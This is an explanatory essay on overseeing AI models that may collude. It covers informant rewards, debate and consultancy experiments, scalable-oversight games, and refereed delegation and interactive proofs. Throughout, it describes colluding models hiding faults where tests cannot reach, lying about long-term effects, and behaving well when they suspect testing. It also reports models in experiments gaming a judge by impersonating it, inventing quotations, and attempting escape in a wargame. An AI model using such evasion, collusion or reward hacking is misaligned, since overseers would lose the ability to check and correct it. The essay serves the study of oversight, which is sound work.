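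Colluding models that expect an informant could also choose a plot too complicated for anyone to explain to a person. They would have to give up simpler plots, but the overseer would face contradictory accusations that may be impossible to resolve.

### False accusations

Rewarding a model for informing also gives it a reason to make things up. If the overseer gives a reward of 8 for every accusation, a model with nothing to report can earn 8 by inventing a conspiracy. Even sincere offers can attract models that have nothing to confess. Redwood Research expects that some models trained on news of such deals would come forward anyway.

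Liu and colleagues make each informant post a second deposit, which it loses if the accusation fails. They check an accusation by watching whether the accused robots then behave as the informant predicted. False accusers ended up with about 6,000, compared with 7,000 for honest robots. Larger deposits would not provide more protection, because the reward rises with them. If the deposit is D and a robot falsely accuses m others, it gains mD if the accusation succeeds and loses D if it fails. It profits on average when the chance of success is above 1/(m + 1), which is 50 percent for one victim and 20 percent for four.

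The overseer therefore needs an independent check that accepts true accusations more often than false ones. Suppose the check accepts a true accusation with probability a and a false one with probability b, and the overseer gives a reward R for an accepted accusation and a penalty F for a rejected one. A supervisor that could get 8 for silence will report a real fault only if aR − (1 − a)F ≥ 8. A model with nothing to report will stay quiet only if bR − (1 − b)F ≤ 0. The smallest R that meets both conditions is 8(1 − b)/(a − b).

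| True accusations accepted | False accusations accepted | Smallest reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 |
| 70% | 30% | 14 | 6 |
| 60% | 40% | 24 | 16 |
| 50% | 50% | none works | none works |

If the check on an accusation is no more accurate than a coin toss, no combination of reward and penalty separates true accusations from false ones. The penalty must also be something the model wants to avoid, so it may not deter a model that expects its developer to replace it soon anyway.

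Idowu and colleagues note that human informants can hand over documents for investigators to assess, while an AI may report summaries or probabilities that are hard to verify. Overseers should therefore reward evidence more than an admission alone, as a commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* recommends. A secret signal is especially good evidence because the overseer can test it without trusting the informant. If an informant reveals the phrase that the other reviewers treat as a signal to approve a design, the overseer can add it to a design with an obvious fault and see whether they approve the design.

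## Why an overseer who cannot follow the reasoning is vulnerable

Rewarding informants works only if the overseer can independently check what they say. Whether this is possible depends on what the overseer doesn't know. Someone who relies on AI systems may be unable to produce an answer, to check an answer that a system supplies, or to foresee what acting on it will do.

Collusion becomes dangerous when the overseer has to take someone's word, either that an answer is right or that its effects will be good. An overseer may be able to check only one of these. A chemist, for example, can confirm that a recipe produces a certain molecule without knowing what the molecule will do to a patient's liver. Being unable to produce an answer does no harm by itself. A person who has forgotten the combination to a safe can try one that an AI suggests and see whether the door opens, so ten models that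 agreed to lie about the combination would gain nothing.

### A proof that few people could follow

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and a large body of code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, with no paper. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

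The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep. But people who maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that another took about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. Nobody has to trust the tool, though, because he published the files and commands so that others could repeat the checks.

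The procedure would have worked even if the proof's author had been hostile. The checking programs ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not affect them. Different people had written the programs in different programming languages, and two had been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof. Sound checkers would have rejected a false proof even if every AI system had agreed to call it valid.

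People still had to check that the proof was of the right statement. That was fairly easy here, because experts had already vetted a short definition of the hypothesis in Lean's library, but it can be much harder. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A colluder that couldn't get a false proof past the checker might instead prove a true statement that closely resembles the one the overseer asked for. The guide also discusses the classification of finite simple groups, another famous theorem. The definitions that matter there take up about 5,600 lines, and its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully.

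### Why a factory or a drug has no such checker

To check a design for a chemical plant in this way, somebody would have to define "safe" in a language that a program can read. They would also have to list every fact the plant's safety depends on, such as how fast the valve corrodes and what tired operators do when an alarm sounds at night. A program could prove that safety follows from the list, but not that the list is true or complete. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, relied on only three standard axioms, which mathematicians had long accepted.

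Engineers can still check parts of a design, for example by recalculating the pressure in a tank or testing a valve until it breaks. These tests will sometimes catch an honest designer's mistakes by luck, but a colluder who knows which tests the overseer can run will put the fault somewhere they don't cover.

Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that patients who take them do better. A trial doesn't require anyone to follow the drug designer's reasoning, so it is an independent check if people run it and read the results themselves. But it detects only harms that appear during the trial and that people measure. A drug whose damage appears after ten years will pass a two-year trial. Such drugs are presumably rare among those that chemists find by honest search, but a designer that wanted to cause harm could look for one.

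### Yudkowsky's case against inspecting plans

In points 28 to 31 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that people overseeing a superintelligence can't close these gaps. Point 28 is that a system better than people at some kind of problem will consider options that never occur to them, so they can't prepare for everything it might do. An overseer who checks a design for leaks, explosions and sabotage won't check for a danger that nobody has thought of. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't create a danger in every field. A Go program considers moves that no human would, but anyone who knows the rules can still see who won.

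The real world has no such rules for working out the result. Point 29 is that an AI's output acts through a world people only partly understand, so they can't tell from the output alone whether its consequences will be good. Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could see every part of it and still not understand why cold air comes out, because it relies on physical laws they don't know. They could build one and put a hand in front of it, which works as a test because an air conditioner's effects are immediate and mild.

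In point 30, Yudkowsky considers a single act powerful enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and concludes that people could not check an AI's plan for any such act before carrying it out. People would ask a superhuman system for a plan because it knows things they don't, and without that knowledge they can't predict what the plan will do. If they could foresee all of the plan's effects, the system would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

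Safety requires less of the overseer than this argument assumes. The overseer only has to rule out a plan's disastrous effects, not predict all of its effects, and can sometimes do so by limiting what the plan can affect. For example, building a small pilot plant in an empty valley limits how many people it could kill, however clever its designer. The argument is most convincing for acts that people can't try on a small scale or undo. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics is about how much of what people want from AI requires such acts.

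An overseer who can't judge the plan might instead judge the planner by how it behaves. Point 31 is meant to rule this out, because a system that understands its situation can choose its behaviour to create a particular impression, including of how intelligent it is. Suppose an honest model passes a safety test 99 percent of the time. A pass roughly doubles the odds that the model is honest if a deceptive one would fail half the time, but leaves the odds unchanged if a deceptive one would also pass 99 percent of the time. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may show only how a model acts when it thinks somebody is watching.

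Yudkowsky's argument depends on the overseer being unable either to check the plan or to rely on the planner, because an overseer who could do one would not need the other. Point 31 also requires that the system has something to hide, recognises when people are watching, and makes no revealing mistakes. Researchers can investigate whether a particular system meets these conditions.

### Judging experts by their results

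Collusion weakens the checks people use when they depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient who doesn't understand surgery can still rely on a surgeon's track record, on whether the surgeon's predictions come true, and on competition from other surgeons.

A model's track record is strong evidence of its reliability only if the next design is like the previous ones. If a model has reviewed 1,000 designs without missing a serious fault, the overseer can be fairly confident that it misses one in fewer than 0.3 percent of similar designs, because a model with that failure rate would have a clean record only about 5 percent of the time. But a colluding model can review 1,000 ordinary designs honestly and lie about the one that affects its goals. Colluding models could also falsify the record if other models compile it, and people who investigated AI agents' behaviour in 2026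 were already relying on AI analysts.

Predictions are harder to fake than reasoning. If a model says that the pressure in a plant's tank will settle at 40 bar, the overseer can read the gauge. Colluding models can respond by telling the truth about whatever people can soon check and lying only about what the plant will do in its tenth year. An overseer with an independent adviser could ask it for a quick experiment whose result would depend on whether the tenth-year forecast was honest. Colluding models would instead suggest an experiment whose result is sure to fit their forecast, or report that no suitable experiment exists.

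Collusion most directly weakens competition. A second surgeon's opinion is useful because that surgeon has no reason to protect the first, but colluding models do have a reason to protect each other. Losing competition also makes the other two methods less reliable, because a rival is often the one who points out that a track record is doctored or that a prediction is too vague to be proven wrong.

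Human experts collude too, and people have coped with it partly because experts are people whom others can question, follow and roughly understand, and because an outsider can usually learn enough of a field to investigate it. If AI models were far more capable than their overseer, the overseer would be unable to learn enough to investigate them. How large the gap must be before this happens is an empirical question.

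### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess. If the overseer's score in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

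Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues used each model's score on a public leaderboard as a rough measure of its general ability. They fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general score was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

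| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is defending the truth | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | notice a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50 percent of the time. The estimates also cover a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so four steps with an 80 percent chance of success each would all succeed only 41 percent of the time.

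These figures are a poor guide to the exact odds for any real system, because they come from fitted lines and the models were following instructions to deceive. The pattern also varied between games. In Mafia, villagers gained more from general ability than the killer did. In Backdoor Code, the saboteur gained more because stronger models more often wrote a fault that worked, although their working faults were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, but they leave this out of their analysis.

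### Weak judges and persuasive models

Other experiments study the judge's position more closely, and many of them compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure whether the arguments helped the judge.

Early results for consultancy were discouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of ways to help people judge AI advice, describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Also in 2024, Wen and colleagues showed that training a model for human approval can encourage convincing but wrong answers. Debate did better than consultancy in studies from 2023 and 2024 where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, since each debater could quote passages that its opponent left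 out. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half began with a false belief about their topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the true statement from a pair 57.6 percent of the time, up from 41.3 percent before. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent, a change well within chance. Hearing an opponent therefore helped, but people who read a full debate were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

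Debate was less reliable for weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Letting the judges discuss the debate didn't always help either. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, also found little benefit in adding judges. Its best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge.

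Human judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. This probably overstates the effect of an average trick, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge, but a debater trying to win would also favor tricks that sway judges.

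### What a critic has to give the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined why a critic helps some judges and not others. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the stronger model could solve 62.5 percent of the problems by itself and the judge only 12.5 percent. Adding the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, mostly by stopping it from approving wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

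In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. For example, a critic might name an input on which the program would fail, and the judge could work through that input. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised its objections as one more opinion. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost no benefit.

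So a good critic helps by turning an answer the judge can't check into a smaller claim it can. The theory of debate is based on the same idea and concerns when this reduction is always possible. If the danger is a faulty valve, the critic may be able to make the reduction by saying which valve to test and how. But if the danger lies in how a hundred harmless-looking parts interact over ten years, there may be no small claim to test. A colluding critic won't offer one even if it exists. It will agree with the proposal, so the judge will hear only one side, as in consultancy, but from two models.

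A judge's weakness matters more when models are trained against that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its solution. The model's rewards soon rose while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90 percent of its answers less than a third of the way through training. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

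Adding a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution largely prevented this. The model's peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers, and its accuracy stayed near the peak for much longer. However, in early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them.

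One of their tests resembles collusion. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to steer the weakened judge toward the wrong verdict, which meant defending those answers. Training still rewarded the two for opposing each other, and the solver gradually stopped following its instruction and reached about the usual accuracy. This supports Christiano's view that training can produce useful checking whatever the models' initial intentions. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction is a weak kind of intention. Models with aims of their own might not give them up so easily.

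Their last experiment was designed to favour the truth as much as possible. They used the correct answers to reward the critic when it led the judge to the right verdict, whether by attacking the solution or defending it. When they trained the same model only to say whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so accurately. Convincing the weaker judge of the truth was much harder, and the critic improved only slowly.

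## When one honest model is enough

A good critic helps a weak judge by pointing to a small claim that the judge can check. When the dispute is about a computation, a referee can force even hostile experts to produce such a claim. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents a general method, called refereed delegation of computation, for people who rent powerful computers they don't trust. It is a refereed game, in which a weak referee settles a dispute between stronger parties by checking a small part of it. The referee gets the right answer if at least one computer is honest, and doesn't have to know which one.

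### Halving a dispute

Suppose the overseer of the chemical plant needs a simulation of the pressure in a tank, which takes 1,048,576 steps. Models A and B both run it. A reports that the pressure stays below the limit, and B reports that it doesn't. The overseer can carry out one step but not a million.

The program's state after a step is everything in its memory at that moment. Each model can summarise a state with a short fingerprint, using a hash function for which nobody can find two states that share a fingerprint. A and B agree on the starting state, because the overseer supplied it, and disagree on the final one. The overseer, acting as referee, then does the following:

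1. Ask both models for the fingerprint of the state halfway along the disputed stretch, and record the answers.
2. If the fingerprints match, keep the second half as the disputed stretch. If they differ, keep the first half.
3. Repeat until the disputed stretch is one step long.
4. Carry out that step and see which model got it wrong.

Suppose B ran the program correctly at first but changed a number at step 700,000.

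| Question | State compared | Fingerprints | Disputed stretch afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | after step 524,288 | match | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | after step 786,432 | differ | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | after step 655,360 | match | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| 4 | after step 720,896 | differ | 655,360 to 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | after step 699,999 | match | 699,999 to 700,000 |

There are 2²⁰ steps, so 20 questions narrow the dispute to one step. B can't avoid this by answering inconsistently, because whatever it answers, the referee still has a range of steps whose starting point both models accept and whose end they dispute. Only one result can be right for the one step that remains.

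The memory may be too large for the referee to read, so the models organise it as a tree of fingerprints. If the memory holds a billion numbers, a model can prove what one of them is by showing the referee that number and about 30 fingerprints. B can't substitute a different number, because the result wouldn't match the fingerprint B has already accepted.

With ten models, the referee picks any two that give different answers, settles their dispute, and discards whichever made a false step. Each dispute removes at least one dishonest model and never an honest one. After at most nine disputes, all the remaining models agree, and since the honest one is still among them, their answer is correct. By then the referee has compared at most 180 pairs of fingerprints and carried out at most nine steps.

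This method needs only one honest model, whereas a vote needs an honest majority. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out in *VerSum* (2014) that it works even if all the dishonest servers cooperate to deceive the client. Suppose each of ten models independently has a 30 percent chance of being honest. The chance of an honest majority is then only about 5 percent, but the chance that at least one model is honest is 97 percent. If the ten are copies that are either all honest or all dishonest, both chances are 30 percent. An overseer therefore still needs variety among the models, though much less than a vote requires.

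An "honest" model here must be correct as well as sincere, because a model that tries to tell the truth but makes an arithmetic mistake will lose its dispute just as a lying model would. Surviving a dispute also doesn't prove that a model is honest in general, since a colluding model can tell the truth until lying would benefit it.

The method works in practice. Canetti and colleagues built a version for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. Van den Hooff and colleagues used the same idea to let a small computer obtain results computed from the whole Bitcoin record, which then contained 30 million transactions. For a narrower class of highly parallel computations, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) gives a method that needs only one round of questions and no fingerprints.

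### Settling a dispute with one experiment

Two models may also disagree about facts that no computation can settle, such as how a protein behaves. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a researcher who must decide which of two programs better predicts protein interactions, when each test requires an expensive laboratory experiment. The researcher would need on the order of 10,000 experiments to estimate the programs' error rates to within about one percentage point.

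When one of two rival experts is honest, the researcher needs to check only one item. The researcher picks the proteins at random and asks both experts to report the true interactions and the programs' predictions. If the experts disagree, the researcher checks one disputed item and then uses all the reports from the expert who was right about it. If the experts colluded and submitted the same invented results, the researcher would have no disagreement to check.

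When two programs are almost equally accurate, the researcher still needs only one check, but the experts may have to do an astronomical amount of work. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this, though experts who already know something about the programs can sometimes do much less.

### Questioning provers who may all be lying

A referee can sometimes catch a false claim even when no expert is honest. When the referee questions an expert, computer scientists call the expert a "prover" and the exchange an "interactive proof".

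Suppose a formula f takes 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and a prover claims that its values over all 1,048,576 combinations add up to K. The referee can work out f for one set of inputs but can't add up a million values. In the sum-check protocol, they proceed like this:

1. The prover supplies a formula g(x), which it says gives the total when the first input is x and the other inputs take every combination of 0 and 1.
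2. The referee checks that g(0) + g(1) = K.
3. The referee picks a random number r and sets the first input to r. The prover must now show that the total over the other 19 inputs is g(r).
4. They repeat this for each remaining input. In the end every input has a fixed value, and the referee calculates f once.

If K is wrong, the prover can pass the second step only by supplying a false g. The false g and the correct formula are different quadratics, so they agree for at most two values of x. Since r is chosen from a billion possibilities, the false claim has at most a two in a billion chance of becoming true in each round, and at most a 40 in a billion chance over all 20 rounds. Otherwise, the referee exposes it with a single calculation. The arithmetic is done modulo a large prime to keep the numbers manageable.

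This idea is central to the proof of the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a referee with limited computing power can settle by questioning one untrusted prover. PSPACE is the class that a computer can settle with limited memory, however long it takes. It includes questions about whether a player can force a win in many kinds of board game. "Limited" means that the time or memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The theorem is that these two classes are the same. A lying prover can keep the referee from establishing the truth, but it has almost no chance of getting a falsehood accepted.

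With two provers, the referee can settle even harder questions, provided the provers can't communicate during questioning, though they may agree on any strategy beforehand. Suppose both claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. The referee picks a border at random, asks the first prover for the colours of the two countries it separates, and asks the second for the colour of just one of them. The referee accepts if the first prover's two colours differ and both provers give the same colour for the country they were both asked about.

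If no such colouring exists, any fixed list of colours gives at least one pair of neighbours the same colour. Suppose the second prover answers from such a list. If the referee picks a border between two matching neighbours, the first prover must either give matching colours or change one of them, and the change contradicts the second prover half the time. On a map with 100 borders, the referee therefore has at least a 1 in 200 chance of catching the lie in each round, and the provers have less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds undetected.

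If the provers could talk during questioning, they would invent two different colours for whichever border came up and never be caught. They would act as a single prover, and the referee could settle only questions in PSPACE. With the provers separated, the referee can settle the questions in NEXP. These include questions whose proofs are far too long for the referee to read, such as whether three colours suffice for a map with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ countries that a short program describes. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved this theorem, MIP = NEXP, in 1990. If a map that large had a single bad border, the referee would almost never pick it, so the provers must encode the colouring in a way that spreads any mistake over a large share of the places the referee might look.

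Copies of one AI model can play the two provers, since the theorem already allows the provers to share a complete strategy. An overseer doesn't need models that reason differently, but must keep each copy from learning what the other is asked.

These theorems have limited use for overseeing AI because they require an explicit mathematical question. The sum-check protocol takes a formula whose inputs were meant to be 0 or 1 and evaluates it at values like 613,204,118. A person may be able to say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but they have no formula for fairness that would accept such a number. Human judgement is an "oracle", meaning a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical results fail when a computation consults an oracle.

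### Debate about informal claims

Debate was designed for claims that depend on human judgement. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems on a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The change's author traces the calculation to show that the value is right. The critic replies that one step relies on a library that behaves differently, the author cites the library's documentation, and the critic objects that the company uses another version. Like the halving method, the debate follows one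 path through a large argument to a small question, so the judge only has to check the version number.

Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play by both sides, a judge with limited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate. A judge who only reads a proposed proof can settle only questions in NP, whose correct answers have short proofs. The result resembles IP = PSPACE, but it still holds when the judge's decisions come from an oracle, so it can cover human judgement. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the number of bits of a debate a judge must inspect can stay very low even for complex tasks.

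Debate assumes that the debaters oppose each other, because the judge sees only what they choose to dispute and won't examine a false claim that the critic lets pass. The game is zero-sum only if the debaters care about nothing except the score. A win is then worth 1 and a loss −1, so no deal can make both better off. But suppose both debaters also want a chemical plant built, and each values that at 5. A critic that exposes a faulty valve in the design wins the debate but stops the plant, and gets 1. A critic that concedes loses the debate but gets the plant built, for a total of −1 + 5 = 4.

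The halving method requires one honest party, whatever its motives. Debate tries to create one by rewarding the debater who exposes a falsehood. If one debater is already honest and capable, the other's motives matter much less. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having what debate needs, which is two models with the right incentives and equal ability, one of which tells the truth. Irving and colleagues themselves recognised that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

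A dishonest debater may also use a vague word early and later choose whichever meaning is convenient. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe a remedy called cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of the debater after each statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. The copy must therefore give an answer that fits every direction the debate might have taken, or risk contradicting the original. Cross-examination works for the same reason as separating two provers, and in theory it extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP.

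All of these theorems assume a judge who decides small questions correctly, but real judges vary. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but not a weaker AI judge, and it helped most when judges began with little confidence.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The early theory also assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. With real debaters, Barnes and Christiano encountered obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments split into many plausible steps, and even an honest expert cannot find the flaw in them.

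A small example uses the number 8,633. If it were prime, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 7,020, so the number has a factor, but the calculation doesn't reveal which. A dishonest debater nevertheless claims that 8,633 is prime, for two reasons:

- no whole number from 2 to 50 divides it
- no whole number from 51 to 92 divides it

(A factor above 92 would be paired with one below 93, so these two claims are enough.) The honest debater knows that one of them is false. With a number this small, it can find the factor, 89, and attack the second claim. But Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, and assume that neither debater can factor it. The honest debater can then say only that one of the claims must be wrong.

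The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's argument, which also has many steps. The judge sees two long arguments, each attacked by a debater who can't point to a mistake. Checking steps at random won't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 has a 2 percent chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, who might learn that factoring is unusually hard. They were more worried by debates between people about physics, including problems about an iceberg and a ball on a string. They managed to build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every physics question they were studying.

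The dishonest debater repeatedly asserts relevant claims that would probably be true if its answer were right, but that each have about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. After ten such claims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, so at least one is almost certainly false, but neither the debater nor its opponent knows which.

Honest arguments are often hard to check in full. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90 percent sure of an answer, yet the expert may be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for the physics questions, two of the arguments reached about 30 statements each with less than half of the argument expanded. Judges often needed to be at least 99 percent sure about a single statement to side with the honest debater.

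Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if checking parts of it at random would probably expose a flaw. The argument must therefore either be fairly short or remain correct unless many of its parts are wrong.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win, and the judge checks very little. But writing out every detail may be far more work than finding the answer, and the debaters can no longer save work by expanding only the disputed parts.

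### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take another approach, in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, one debater, Alice, answers a question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Alice picks a claim where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process for that claim. A human judge decides whether the last claim is true. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more the further off he was.

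Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one claim is false and that each is 90 percent likely to be true. If Alice objects that his estimate for some claim is too low, and the judge then rules on it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she can't benefit from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

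But Bob could say the same about a sound argument. If all ten claims are true, each of his estimates is only 0.1 too low, yet he still rejects the conclusion. With 1,000 claims, errors of just 0.001 each could lead him to reject it. The debate provides no way to distinguish a sound argument this sensitive to small errors from an obfuscated one.

For this reason, the method guarantees success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability

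ρ·ε

of being wrong. An argument that fails if any one of ten claims fails has ρ = 10. By contrast, suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug show that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

Alice must also be able to correctly answer every question that arises in her argument. If she can't, or if no stable argument exists, she will tend to lose even when her answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because it errs on the side of safety, and Bob can still defeat false arguments that are unstable. The requirement may rule out a lot of mathematics, where a single false step can ruin a proof. They suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for the rest.

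The guarantee has other limits. It applies on average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. Bob's work grows roughly eightfold with each claim that Alice adds in a round, so she must split her argument into only a few claims at a time. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy of manageable size exists, but not that training will find it. The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

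### Checking a robust argument at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability requirement but simplifies Bob's job. Alice divides her argument into claims and states which are true. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a claim at random for the next round.

In their example, Alice says that a modelling assumption is justified because two-thirds of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If most papers don't, she must be lying about at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two-thirds that she cites, so he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking one she lied about. But if she cites only 50 papers out of 99, a single false citation would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. He can reject that argument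 as too sensitive.

If an argument has d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate. For three levels with ρ = 4, this minimum is 1 in 64, and 300 repetitions raise it to about 99 percent. Checking everything could mean reading 99³, or about 970,000, claims. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question.

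Bob doesn't need to know which claims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them. If those dependencies are explicit, an ordinary program with a source of random numbers could replace him, leaving Alice with no critic to collude with. A person would still have to judge the last claim correctly, and someone would have to confirm that the smaller claims support the larger one.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a single untrusted prover. Their method works if a computation's result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements it uses were wrong. If a false result needs at least 1 percent of the judgements to be false, checking 500 at random will find a false one more than 99 percent of the time. The prover must also show that its questions were the right ones, and most of the paper's mathematics deals with this step. They argue that important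 results should be this robust anyway, because human judgement is unreliable, and that asking several people each question could make them so.

Li and colleagues prove that, in general, any method that treats human judgement as an oracle needs a number of judgements proportional to ρᵈ, so their method needs about as few as possible. If a fragile argument depends on every one of a million judgements, the judge may have to check nearly all of them.

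### What identifying the honest model requires

A referee needs a claim that breaks down into steps small enough to check. The pressure simulation breaks down this way, but the halving method doesn't test whether the input data are true. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a related concern about theories of debate, which usually assume that the right answer is a function with a suitable logical structure. The paper argues that the theory should centre on learning.

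An honest party must also be able to find the false step. In a computation, it can rerun the program. In an informal debate, it may detect that a plan is dangerous but be unable to identify which of 1,000 assumptions is wrong, and a more capable opponent can make the error harder to find by choosing how to divide the argument. Random checks can replace the honest party's skill only when a false conclusion requires many false steps.

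The record must be impossible to alter, so the fingerprints must be stored on a machine that the models can't control. Otherwise, a liar can replace its earlier answer once it sees where the dispute is heading. The models also must not control the saved copies used in cross-examination or the random numbers that decide what the referee checks, because a colluder that can predict these numbers knows where it is safe to lie. With two provers, the overseer must also keep each one's questions secret from the other, again using machines that the models can't control.

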